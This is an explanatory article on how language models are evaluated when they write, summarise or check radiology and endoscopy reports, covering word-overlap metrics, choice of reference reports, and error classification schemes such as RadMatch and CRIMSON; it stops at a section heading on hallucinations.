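# Evaluating language models on imaging and endoscopy reports: findings, impressions, error types and the reliability of grading

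## What findings and impressions are, and what models are asked to do with them

A radiology report is a doctor's written interpretation of an imaging examination, such as computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An endoscopy report records an examination in which a doctor passes a camera into the body, most often into the stomach or the large bowel. Both usually describe what the doctor saw in a part called the findings, where each observation is a finding. The impression follows and gives the conclusions, likely diagnoses and advice. Some hospitals call it the conclusion.

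Researchers now ask language models (programs that generate text, some of which also take images as input) to write such reports, summarise them and check them for errors. The quality of the output depends heavily on which part of the report the model had to produce and what material it was given.

### An example report

This report is fictional, but its layout is typical of an abdominal CT.

> Indication: 58-year-old woman with three days of left lower abdominal pain and fever. Diverticulitis?
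>
> Technique: CT of the abdomen and pelvis with intravenous contrast.
>
> Comparison: CT of the abdomen and pelvis 14 months earlier.
>
> Findings: Wall thickening along 6 cm of the sigmoid colon, with several diverticula and stranding of the surrounding fat. No abscess. No free air. Solid 2.1 cm mass in the upper pole of the left kidney, previously 1.4 cm. No hydronephrosis. Unchanged 9 mm cyst in the right lobe of the liver. Gallbladder, spleen, pancreas and adrenal glands normal. Mild degenerative change in the lumbar spine.
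>
> Impression: 1. Acute sigmoid diverticulitis without abscess or perforation. 2. Growing solid mass in the left kidney, suspicious for renal cell carcinoma. Recommend referral to urology.

Diverticula are small pouches in the bowel wall, and diverticulitis is inflammation of them. Stranding means streaks in the fat, a sign of inflammation nearby. Free air is gas outside the bowel, which suggests a perforation. Hydronephrosis is swelling of a kidney caused by urine that cannot drain.

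The indication states the referring doctor's question. The technique and comparison lines record how the scan was done and which earlier scan the radiologist had available. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests similar content. It also asks radiologists to answer any specific clinical question or state what prevents an answer. For the impression, it asks for a specific diagnosis where possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of the plausible alternatives) where appropriate, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis.

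Real reports vary in how they label findings and in how many normal findings they include. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization to Multiple Anatomies*, had to collect 537 candidate headings under which findings might appear in one hospital database. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* reviewed six sets of guidelines and found that only three recommend reporting normal findings. The consensus template in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* leaves clearly benign additional findings, such as a simple cyst, to the radiologist's discretion. According to the patient guide *All About Your Radiology Report*, if a report never mentions the spleen, the radiologist usually looked at it and saw nothing wrong. Because this is not always true, a grader has to decide whether to treat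 an unmentioned organ as reported normal.

### What the impression adds

In the example's impression, the radiologist left out the liver cyst and the worn spine and put the diverticulitis ahead of the kidney mass. The radiologist also combined thickening, diverticula and stranding into one diagnosis and changed "no free air" to "without perforation". The first item answers the question in the indication and includes two pertinent negatives, which are statements that something relevant to the clinical question is absent. The second item is unrelated to that question but is included because the mass may be cancer, and it ends in advice. The word "suspicious" expresses a degree of certainty that appears nowhere in the findings.

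Another radiologist could reasonably have put the kidney mass first, as the greater long-term danger, or added that the patient should have a colonoscopy once the inflammation settles. Either version would be acceptable but would share relatively few words with the one above. Chen and colleagues saw a trace of this extra work in their CT reports of the abdomen and pelvis, where the impressions were shorter than the findings but used more different words.

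Referring doctors rely on the impression. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (2018) cites studies, one of them from 1988, in which more than half of referring physicians read only the impression. That evidence is old, but *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, a survey of clinicians at one South African hospital, points the same way. In it, 91.7% of clinicians rejected reports with findings but no final comment, and 89.6% wanted a diagnosis in that comment. They still wanted the detail, with 77.8% preferring the radiologist to address every organ system, normal or not.

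### How reports differ between examinations

Much of the research on report writing by models concerns chest X-rays, whose reports are short. In Chen and colleagues' collection, the findings averaged 49 words for a chest X-ray, 174 for an MRI of the pelvis and 205 for an MRI of the abdomen. The findings were longer than the impression for every type of scan. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, found that impressions averaged 2.7 numbered points for abdominal CT, 2.8 for chest CT and 4.6 for MRI. The MRI figure is high because they picked the MRI reports with the longest impressions.

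CT findings mostly describe size, shape and density, and MRI findings add how bright a tissue appears under different scanner settings. PET/CT lays a map of a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar that many cancers take up, over a CT scan. The reports in one collection described in *templar* (2026) therefore give a lesion's location, size, density and tracer uptake, often as SUVmax, the highest standardised uptake value in the lesion. They also cover lymph nodes and distant metastases. The findings of a whole-body PET report run to 250 to 500 words, according to *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* (Tie, Shin and colleagues, 2023). But reports at Oxford averaged only 184 words in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026), so length depends partly on local habit.

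Endoscopy reports differ more in kind because the endoscopist intervenes as well as examines. Thomson, Beg and Kothari (2026), in *Optimizing Endoscopy Reporting*, want the report to record how far the examination reached, the landmarks confirming this, the size, shape, colour and site of each abnormality, and every biopsy or other intervention. The European standard in *STAndardization of Reports (the STAR project) Upper gastrointestinal endoscopy* (2025) adds the cleanliness of the lining, the sedation and other drugs given, and the duration of the examination. The diagnosis at the end of the report is provisional if tissue has gone to the laboratory, and Thomson and colleagues ask endoscopists to separate what they judged by eye from the pending microscope result.

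### The tasks

Studies set models five main tasks.

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from images | Images, sometimes with the indication and earlier scans | The findings |
| Whole report from images | The same | Findings and impression |
| Impression from findings | The findings as text, often with the indication | The impression |
| Summary for patients | The report, or only its impression | A plain-language account |
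| Error check | The report, sometimes with image evidence | A verdict, or a list of errors |

The candidate report is the text being graded. The reference report is the text a grader compares it with, usually the clinician's original. A reader is a clinician who grades reports in a study, and an automatic grader is a formula or language model that scores a candidate without a clinician. When a model checks a report for errors, graders score the model's verdict, since the report is the input.

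The first two tasks need images, the third and fourth use only text, and some error-checking tasks use images while others use only text. The difference matters because a grader can fairly blame a model only for errors it could have avoided using its input.

### Writing from images

A model that writes findings from a scan has to describe what the scan shows. A grader can mark it down for missing a kidney mass, inventing a second one, or getting the side or size wrong. The original report is an imperfect guide for this grading because it contains a good deal that no image shows. For *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), a physician read 500 sentences from chest CT reports to check which statements name something the scan shows. History, recommendations, comparisons and remarks about the examination itself did not count.

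Comparisons with earlier scans cause the most trouble. In the example, the new scan alone can't show that the mass used to measure 1.4 cm, so a model without the earlier scan shouldn't lose marks for leaving that out, but it should lose marks for writing "unchanged". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models trained on ordinary reports, but without the earlier scans, learn to copy phrases such as "stable compared to previous study". Such a phrase is a guess even when it happens to match the reference.

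Some projects have the model write only the findings, as *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation* (2025) does for scans of lymphoma patients. Others request an impression. *SDR* (2026) prompts for both findings and impression from one chest X-ray, and *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) includes prompts for a numbered impression directly from the CT volume, with recommendations in one version. When an impression is requested, a grader can expect interpretation and sensible priorities, and where the model wrote both parts, can also check that the impression matches the findings. But without the indication, the model lacks the referring doctor's question, so it might still name the diverticulitis, but whether it lists it first is partly luck.

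In endoscopy, the images show only selected moments of the procedure. The model in *From Scope to Script* (Kaklamanos, Kristinsdottir and colleagues, 2025) wrote findings from at most 12 still images that the physician had taken during the procedure. In one case it left out biopsies from the upper and lower gullet, and in another it gave the wrong distance from the front teeth to the junction of gullet and stomach. The researchers attribute both errors to the stills, which may not show a biopsy and have no scale. The errors still deserve different treatment, because the model had no information about the biopsies but could have left out a distance it could not measure.

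*GI-Bench* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) narrows the task further. Models receive one still image and write one or two sentences of findings, then one or two of follow-up advice. Because every image contains exactly one lesion from a fixed list of 20 types, the scores measure how well a model describes a lesion that somebody has already found and photographed. They don't measure how often a model would report a lesion in a healthy bowel.

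### Working from text

When a model writes an impression from the findings, they are its only evidence. If the radiologist overlooked a tumour, an impression that also omits it is correct for the task, even though the omission is bad for the patient. The grader can judge the impression's selection, order, interpretation and advice against the findings. Tie and colleagues also supplied the indication, so their models could be judged on whether they addressed the clinical question, and added a code for the physician whose style the model should follow. They point out that a single case can have several acceptable impressions, so one that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong. The reference impression may also contain something the radiologist knew but never wrote in the findings, which no model could recover. Lanzafame, Gulli and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots in Radiology*,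 describe a related text-only task, moving free text into a structured template, where the grader mainly has to check that nothing was lost or changed.

Radiologists do not routinely write patient summaries, so there is usually no reference to compare a model's summary with. Paschali and colleagues gave their models only the impression, so a summary of the example could not be faulted for omitting the liver cyst. Because they had no reference, they changed known words in the impression, such as "mild" to "severe", and tested whether the new summary reflected the change. They counted a finding as faithfully kept only if the summary preserved its condition, location, severity and certainty, though plain words could replace technical ones.

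A text-only score can't measure whether a report matches the images, and error checking shows this most clearly. Warr and colleagues gave models the findings and conclusion of PET/CT reports and asked whether the findings supported the conclusion. They planted errors by changing only the conclusion, for instance by swapping left and right, so every planted error was detectable from the text. Suppose the radiologist in the example had written "left kidney" in both places and the mass was in the right one. The report would be consistent, and a text-only checker would be right to pass it. The study also treated the original reports as free of inconsistencies, so a checker that caught a real inconsistency in one of them would be marked as raising a false alarm.

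*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) also gives the checker evidence from the image, so it could catch errors of the wrong-kidney type. Adding image evidence also makes the answer key harder to build. In this paper, a keyword program searches each report for negation and uncertainty, and its output contributes to the answer key, so its mistakes can end up in the key.

### Word overlap, and why it fails

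Early work scored candidates by counting the words they shared with a reference. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. ROUGE, from text summarisation, mainly measures how many of the reference's words or sequences occur in the candidate.

Take the sentence "Solid 2.1 cm mass in the upper pole of the left kidney" as the reference, and a candidate that differs only in having "right" for "left". Eleven of the twelve words match, so ROUGE on single words is 11/12, or 0.92. BLEU in its usual form takes the geometric mean of the matches for sequences of one, two, three and four words:

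(11/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.83

A correct candidate might read, "The left kidney contains a solid upper pole mass measuring 21 mm." Seven of its twelve words match the reference, for a ROUGE of 0.58. No four-word sequence matches, so BLEU without smoothing is zero. The earlier sentence, which could send a surgeon to the wrong kidney, scores much higher on both. Deleting the "no" from "no abscess" also lowers the scores very little, because it changes only one word in a report of about a hundred. *RadSight* (2026) rejects these scores for the same two reasons: they give a negation no more weight than any other word, and they penalise valid synonyms such as "heart enlargement" for "cardiomegaly".

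Tie and colleagues measured how closely word-overlap scores follow clinical judgement. One physician rated model-written impressions for 200 PET reports, and the researchers compared these ratings with each score using rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.41 for BLEU and 0.40 for ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A second physician's ratings correlated with the first's at 0.65, though on only 20 cases. Word overlap is therefore somewhat related to the physician's ratings, perhaps because a very bad impression tends to share few words with a good one, but it matches them much less closely than a second physician's ratings do.

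Researchers still use word-overlap scores. In 2025, Kaklamanos and colleagues reported a BLEU of 0.32 and a ROUGE of 0.55 for their endoscopy model and interpreted them as high concordance with the physicians' reports. The wrong distance in their example would have counted as only one or two mismatched numbers among all the words of the report.

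## Choosing the report or image that answers are graded against

A grader needs a reference to decide whether a candidate report is right, and for reports written from images there are four main choices.

| Standard | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The original report | Almost nothing, since the hospital already has it | Findings the radiologist overlooked or chose not to write down, and other acceptable ways of writing the report |
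| A report revised by a panel | Several radiologists' time for every scan | Other acceptable ways of writing the report, and any disagreement within the panel |
| Several equivalent references | A language model to rewrite each report, and radiologists to check a sample | Whatever the original report missed |
| The image itself | A fresh reading of every scan | The patient's history, and earlier scans unless the reader has them too |

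A panel that replaces an incomplete report has to read the images again, and radiologists agree much less about images than about text. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and separately labelled the written reports. Across four common conditions, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 for the reports and from 0.15 to 0.67 for the images.

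The lowest value was for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. One radiologist marked it as present in 44 images and the other in 165. A senior radiologist then settled the disagreements, and the final counts of positive, uncertain and negative images all matched the second radiologist's, so the senior radiologist apparently adopted the second one's view throughout. Another senior radiologist might have settled on a count closer to 44, and a model that often reports atelectasis would then have scored much worse.

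Grading reports directly against the image has the same difficulty. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to check 200 chest X-ray reports, half written by a model and half by radiologists, against the images. The two radiologists' rankings of reports on the same X-ray by omissions had a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.386. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a grader still needs the image to catch a finding missing from both the candidate and the reference.

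The image also lacks information that the original radiologist had. Of the Cambridge reports, 148 recorded consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), but in 93 of those cases the image labels did not. The senior radiologist attributed many disagreements to reading images without the patient's history. An area of increased density could be called consolidation or described with a less specific term, and radiologists often use what they know about the patient to decide. It is unfair to mark down a model that receives only the image for choosing the vaguer term.

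### When the reference does not mention a finding

Suppose a candidate report for the diverticulitis CT in the previous section includes a small bladder stone. The radiologist's report doesn't mention the bladder. There may be no stone, or the radiologist may have missed it or left it out as unimportant.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, measured how often radiologists leave out findings that are present. Two radiologists re-read chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, and the researchers compared the new readings with the combined findings and impression sections of the original reports.

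| Condition | Share of cases with the condition where the report left it out | Share of reports without a mention where the condition was present |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

A grader who assumes a patient has no enlarged heart when the report doesn't mention one will be right about 93% of the time. But the assumption is often wrong for the patients who matter most to the score. If a model correctly reported all 32 enlarged hearts, the grader would mark 14 of those statements as unsupported findings.

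Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the way radiologists work. In intensive care, for example, a doctor may ask only whether a tube is in the right place, so the radiologist may not mention a mildly enlarged heart. Some of the gaps are probably disagreements instead, given how little the Cambridge radiologists agreed about atelectasis.

Radiologists are also selective about which normal results they write down. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label 735 reports from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection of chest X-rays. The findings ruled out pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in 335 reports, but ruled out atelectasis in only five. A grader can therefore infer little from a report that does not mention atelectasis. In the Cambridge set, the reports for 123 of the 165 images with atelectasis did not record it as present, and nearly all of those reports did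 not mention it.

Evaluators differ in how they treat findings that a report doesn't mention, and the choice can change a score noticeably. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* tested an image model on Merlin, a collection of abdominal CT scans with labels that mark each of 30 findings as present, absent or unmentioned. The score was the chance that the model ranks a scan with a finding above a scan without it. The model scored 92.3% when the researchers skipped unmentioned findings and 88.9% when they counted them as absent. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because some unmentioned findings may have been present.

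Models that check reports have the same problem. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes some checking models that rejected nearly every correct negative statement about an unmentioned finding, and others that accepted nearly every one. The first kind causes false alarms, and the second accepts denials of findings that are present. The choice of checker partly determined whether training appeared to improve the model being tested, so the paper recommends that evaluators state how they read unmentioned findings.

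A grader must also decide how much a negative statement rules out. Under the rules in *RadMatch* (2026), "no hydronephrosis" does not rule out a lesion in the kidney, but calling an organ normal rules out abnormalities in that organ. A candidate report that adds a cyst in the spleen therefore contradicts the example report, where the radiologist called the spleen normal, but one that adds a cyst in the right kidney does not.

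It helps to record separately whether the reference mentions a finding and whether the finding is present, as the radiologists in *CLEAR* (2025) were asked to do. The evaluator can then count a finding the model added as unsupported if the reference rules it out, and send the other added findings to a radiologist who has the images. If nobody can check the images, the evaluator can at least count these findings separately. Ignoring them would let a model add findings the reference doesn't mention without penalty.

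### Equivalent references

Even a complete reference is only one acceptable version of the report. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of version affects a model's score. With a radiologist's guidance, they divided differences in reporting practice into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Layout, and which section holds which content | Headings for each organ, or continuous prose |
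| Completeness | How many normal findings the radiologist lists | Every normal structure, or mainly the key abnormalities |
| Granularity | Anatomical detail and measurements | A nodule in a named segment of the right upper lobe, or in the right lung |
| Language | Terms, expressions of doubt, and ways of stating that something is absent | "No pleural effusion", or "pleural spaces are clear" |

The researchers then had o3, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite existing reports in up to 12 ways, changing one aspect at a time. The same model, with a different prompt, checked that each rewrite made the intended change and kept the clinical meaning. If a rewrite failed this check, the model tried again, with at most five attempts in total. The researchers excluded rewrites that would have required invented information, such as a measurement the radiologist never gave.

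Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. Two rated each pair, a third joined if they disagreed, and a fourth decided if all three gave different answers. They judged 89.4% of pairs equivalent and found a minor discrepancy in 9.4%. Six pairs, or 1.2%, had a major discrepancy that could change a doctor's decisions. In a separate test of realism, the rewritten report scored at least as well as the original in 92.7% of pairs. But the radiologists' ratings of equivalence were unanimous for only 68.5% of pairs.

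The high figure also depends on the instructions, which told the radiologists that a report listing every normal finding could be equivalent to one with only the key abnormalities. That is reasonable if the treating doctor would act the same way on both, but it can hide the loss of a pertinent negative. The researchers gave o3 "No evidence of intraabdominal free air" and "Visualized upper abdomen is normal" as one example of equivalent wording, but a surgeon worried about a perforated bowel would probably want the first.

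#### How a score can fall from 0.833 to 0

One X-ray in the study had a reference that mentioned a stable granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, in the left lung. The candidate, written by a model called CheXagent, left out the granuloma but correctly reported no abnormality of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The researchers scored it with GREEN, a language model that counts matched findings and errors. GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. Against the original reference the candidate scored 0.833, which is the result that five matches and one error would give:

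5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 0.833

The rewritten reference condensed the normal findings about the pleura into a broader statement. GREEN no longer treated the candidate's normal findings as matches, and no other matches remained. With no matches and at least one error, the result is always zero:

0 / (0 + 1) = 0

The candidate was the same in both comparisons and missed the granuloma each time. The difference came entirely from how the reference expressed the normal findings.

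#### Changes in ranking

The full experiment used nine models and 13,533 chest X-ray studies from four public collections. The models wrote only the findings, and Jeong and colleagues compared each model's average score under the original and rewritten references. Scores from CRIMSON, an automatic grader that ignores normal findings, changed least, while scores from RadGraph-F1, which compares medical terms and the relations between them, changed most. To compare scoring methods, the researchers divided each change by the method's usual spread across models and collections. The middle half of the resulting values spanned 0.08 on average for CRIMSON, 0.25 for GREEN and 0.74 for RadGraph-F1.

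These shifts can change which model ranks first. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third on RadCliQ-v1, which combines several automatic scores. When the references had fewer normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across the 12 kinds of rewrite, Libra was significantly worse than CheXOne in six, level with it in four and significantly better in two.

A model scores higher when its usual wording happens to match the reference. In one collection, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. Rewriting the references to describe the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) together changed both models' RadCliQ-v1 scores, though their ability to read X-rays had not changed. MedVersa's score rose by 0.07 and MedGemma-4B's fell by 0.13, on a scale reversed so that higher is better.

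However, a typical rewrite reversed the order of two models and changed the statistical conclusion in only about 7% of comparisons scored with RadCliQ-v1, or ten of the 144 pairwise comparisons among nine models on four collections. A change of style is unlikely to make a poor model look excellent, but it can decide which of two similar models ranks higher. Combining two or three changes of style generally caused more reversals.

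Equivalent references also do nothing about omissions. If the original radiologist overlooked a tumour, all 12 rewrites will omit it too.

### Findings, impression or both

Leaderboards mostly grade the findings alone. According to Jeong and colleagues, on 9 September 2026 the public leaderboard ReXrank listed 29 models for writing findings and nine for writing findings and impression together. Findings are a natural choice for testing whether a model can describe an image, but radiologists differ in how they divide content between the two sections. Comparisons with earlier scans may appear in the findings, the impression or both, and so may lists of possible diagnoses.

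In one of the study's examples, a radiologist described a hazy area in the right lung and gave three possible explanations in both the findings and the impression. An equally acceptable version gives the explanations only in the impression. If a grader reads only the findings, a candidate report that lists the same three explanations there matches the first version but appears to make unsupported claims when compared with the second. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that grading findings alone exaggerates the effect of moving content between sections. They kept this method because evaluators usually work this way.

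Some reports have no separate findings section. When the researchers excluded these, the CheXpert Plus test set shrank from 200 studies to 61, and the MIMIC-CXR set from 3,269 to 2,882. The remaining studies may not represent the original set, particularly for CheXpert Plus, which lost more than two-thirds of its studies. A report without a findings heading can still contain findings. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) uses a language model to look for observations elsewhere in reports that have a labelled impression but no labelled findings.

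Fytas and colleagues tested whether the answers change when evaluators take them from a different section of the same report. Radiologists labelled the findings and the impression of the 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately, and agreement between the two sets of labels was low. Kappa was 0.20 for atelectasis, 0.33 for pleural effusion, 0.38 for lung opacity and 0.45 for consolidation. The four values average 0.34, although the paper's text gives 0.31.

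The labels differed partly because radiologists use the two sections for different purposes. Atelectasis was present in 179 findings sections but only 98 impressions, and an enlarged heart in 188 findings sections but only 101 impressions, which would fit with radiologists leaving less important observations out of the impression. Pneumonia was present in more impressions (54) than findings sections (36), probably because it is a diagnosis that radiologists infer from what they see.

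The researchers used both sets of labels to rank image classifiers, which give a probability for each condition but do not write reports. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks an image with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For consolidation, two classifiers called R-POOL and D-PC scored 0.69 and 0.68 with labels from the impression. With labels from the findings, R-POOL fell to 0.59 and D-PC scored 0.67. Only 37 findings sections and 44 impressions recorded consolidation, so chance may account for part of the change. Even so, an evaluator's conclusion about these classifiers would have depended on which section the labels came from.

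Changing from report labels to image labels also changed how the classifiers ranked. In the Cambridge set, the classifier that ranked first for atelectasis under both radiologists' report labels ranked ninth under the image labels. The ranking for pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history, hardly changed.

For most factual checks, it makes sense to search both the findings and the impression of the reference report before calling a candidate's statement unsupported, so that a correct diagnosis isn't penalised merely because the radiologist wrote it in the other section. The evaluator can judge separately whether the model put the statement in a suitable section.

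### Which standard to use

For findings written from images, the best reference is one that radiologists have checked against the images, with disputed findings marked. If that is too expensive for the whole test set, radiologists can check a sample and the evaluator can use original reports for the rest. Fytas and colleagues recommend image labels for testing what a model can detect in the X-ray alone, and report labels for testing whether it agrees with an interpretation that draws on the patient's history. A test of fine anatomical detail needs detailed references, since an evaluator can't use a brief report to confirm the segment in which a model has placed a nodule.

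When a model writes an impression or a patient summary from text, the standard is the text it received. A panel that revises the original impression after looking at the images again could make the test less fair, because the panel may add details the model couldn't have known.

The remaining choice is whether references should follow one hospital's habits. A hospital choosing a model for its own use has good reason to test it on its own reports, because its radiologists and referring doctors are used to a certain layout and level of detail. Jeong and colleagues argue that following such conventions can be part of a report's quality. A public benchmark, however, shouldn't rank a model lower because one hospital's radiologists list every normal structure, so the researchers recommend scoring against several equivalent references and publishing how much the scores and rankings vary.

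Another weakness of local references is that they contain local omissions as well as local style. If radiologists in an intensive care unit rarely mention mildly enlarged hearts, a model that leaves them out will score well. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that models trained on such reports learn to under-report in the same way. A hospital can reduce the problem by using its own reports to judge layout, wording and detail, while radiologists check a sample of the model's reports against the images for missed and invented findings.

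## Classifying errors and weighing how serious they are

After comparing a candidate report with the reference, a grader has to classify the differences. Most schemes start from unsupported findings, omissions and attribute errors.

An unsupported finding is an abnormality that the candidate report states but the reference or image does not support. For example, *RadMatch* tested a CT model called Merlin on abdominal scans. In 86% of the studies whose reference described a prostate, Merlin's reports stated that the uterus had been surgically removed.

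An omission is a finding in the reference or image that the candidate leaves out, such as the growing kidney mass in the diverticulitis CT from the first section. An attribute error is a mistake in describing a finding that both reports mention. Suppose an MRI of the lower back shows a slipped disc pressing on the left L5 nerve root, and the candidate puts it on the right. The disc is real and the candidate includes it, but a surgeon who relied on the report could operate on the wrong side.

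### From six categories to ten attributes

For ReXVal, a set of chest X-ray reports released in 2023, six radiologists counted the errors in each report under six categories. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) uses a later dataset that keeps those six categories and adds a seventh for poor writing. Newer schemes mostly divide the original categories more finely. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) checks eight attributes of every finding that both reports mention, and RadMatch checks ten.

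| ReXVal category | Closest equivalent in CRIMSON | Closest equivalent in RadMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding absent from the reference | False finding | Unsupported finding |
| Omitted finding | Missing finding | Omission |
| Wrong location or position | Location or side | Location; side |
| Wrong severity | Severity or extent | Grade; extent |
| Comparison absent from the reference | Comparison over time | Comparison over time |
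| Omitted change since an earlier scan | Comparison over time | Comparison over time |
| No category of its own | Appearance; measurement; certainty; overinterpretation; underinterpretation | Appearance; measurement; certainty; diagnosis; status (normal or abnormal) |

The additions matter most for CT and MRI reports, which contain many measurements. If a report gives the size of a 4 cm tumour as 2 cm, a grader using only the ReXVal categories has to classify the mistake as an error of severity or leave it out.

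RadMatch grades each difference as major if it would change the patient's management and minor if the candidate is partly right. It then gives every finding one of five verdicts:

- correct, if there is no difference
- partial, if the differences are all minor
- incorrect, if there is a major difference or one report calls normal what the other calls abnormal
- missing, if only the reference has the finding
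- spurious, if only the candidate has it

RadMatch does not count partial matches as errors, and it counts a finding with several major differences as one error. A kidney mass reported on the wrong side and with the wrong size is one error in RadMatch, while CRIMSON deducts marks for each mistake.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme with 12 aspects. For location, severity, description and comparison, the scheme also distinguishes between details the candidate left out, made up or got wrong. This helps developers because a model that never gives the severity of a finding needs different training from one that often gives the wrong severity.

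### Hard cases

Two graders can use the same categories and still reach different totals. An evaluator should settle the following cases before grading starts.

#### A flipped negative

Suppose the reference reports moderate pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and the candidate states that there is none. A grader could count two errors, an omission and a false statement. *RadMatch* counts one and marks it "incorrect", because the two reports' statements answer the same question. CRIMSON also counts one, but only because it ignores normal findings, so it discards the candidate's statement and treats the oedema as missing.

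Counting this as one error makes more sense, since the candidate report contains one mistake. But a denial can do more harm than an omission, because a doctor who reads "no pulmonary oedema" may stop looking for it. Neither scheme adds a larger penalty for the denial, though an evaluator can use RadMatch's verdicts to report denials separately from omissions.

RadMatch treats a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side as one attribute error instead of an omission plus an unsupported finding. If a candidate report states a finding in one place and denies it in another, the denial counts as an error.

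#### A dropped pertinent negative

If a doctor orders a CT to rule out a pulmonary embolism and the candidate report never mentions embolism, RadMatch counts a significant error because the report doesn't answer the doctor's question. If nobody had asked about embolism, RadMatch would class "no pulmonary embolism" as a routine statement and not count its omission as an error.

CRIMSON would not count the error in either case because Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings. Evaluators who use CRIMSON need to check separately whether the candidate answered the clinical question.

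#### A changed hedge

RadMatch ranks expressions of certainty in this order: "consistent with", "suspicious for", "possibly", "less likely", "unlikely", and a plain statement that something is absent. A change of one step is a minor error, and a change of two or more is major. If the reference calls a kidney mass "suspicious for renal cell carcinoma", then "possibly renal cell carcinoma" is a minor error and "unlikely to be renal cell carcinoma" is major.

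There are two exceptions. First, any added doubt about a life-threatening finding makes the match incorrect. If a scan was meant to rule out pulmonary embolism and the reference reads "no pulmonary embolism", then "no definite pulmonary embolism" is an error. Second, doubt about the cause of a finding does not make the finding itself doubtful, so "effusion, possibly due to heart failure" still counts as a definite effusion.

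RadMatch also has to classify every hedged statement as normal or abnormal. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" counts as abnormal and "pneumonia unlikely" as normal, so replacing one with the other counts as a complete reversal. That may be too strict for radiologists who use both phrases when they doubt that the patient has pneumonia.

#### An invented comparison with an earlier scan

Suppose the reference describes a lung nodule without comparing it to an earlier scan. Under RadMatch's rules, calling the nodule "unchanged" in the candidate is a minor error, and calling it "enlarging" is a major one. If the nodule is growing according to the reference, "unchanged" is also a major error.

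Treating an invented "unchanged" leniently is questionable, because a doctor who reads that a nodule is stable may cancel a follow-up scan. If the model received no earlier scan, evaluators should count such statements separately, whatever severity the scheme gives them.

The opposite error is less informative, because RadMatch counts it as an error when a model leaves out that a nodule is "new", even if the model had only the current scan. This made little difference in the RadMatch researchers' comparison of CT models, where excluding these errors lowered the count by at most 0.11 per report.

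#### A more specific diagnosis

A candidate report may contain a more definite diagnosis than the reference. If the reference has "indeterminate liver lesion" and the candidate has "liver metastasis", CRIMSON records overinterpretation and RadMatch records a major error of diagnosis. But writing "bronchiectasis" for "dilated bronchi" is not an error, because bronchiectasis means dilated bronchi.

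The severity of an underinterpretation depends on what the vaguer term leaves out. RadMatch treats "opacity" in place of "pneumonia" as a major error, since pneumonia needs treatment, and "hypodense lesion" in place of "simple cyst" as a minor one. An evaluator may not want to penalize the vaguer term if the model did not receive the patient's history.

Extra anatomical detail is harder to judge. If the reference places a consolidation in the right lower lobe and the candidate also names the segment, RadMatch records no error, even though the segment may be wrong.

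#### One error repeated in findings and impression

A candidate report that puts a kidney mass on the wrong side in both the findings and the impression contains a single error. RadMatch merges statements about the same observation before comparing the reports, and keeps the impression's wording if the statements differ in certainty. It does not merge a left-sided mass in the findings with a right-sided one in the impression, because that would hide the mismatch between the two sections.

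In the diverticulitis CT, the thickened bowel wall and the streaks in the surrounding fat are signs of one process, so RadMatch counts them as one finding. It would count an abscess separately because an abscess needs its own treatment. If the candidate missed the diverticulitis, RadMatch would record one error, while a grader who counted each sign would record several.

### What counts as a hallucination

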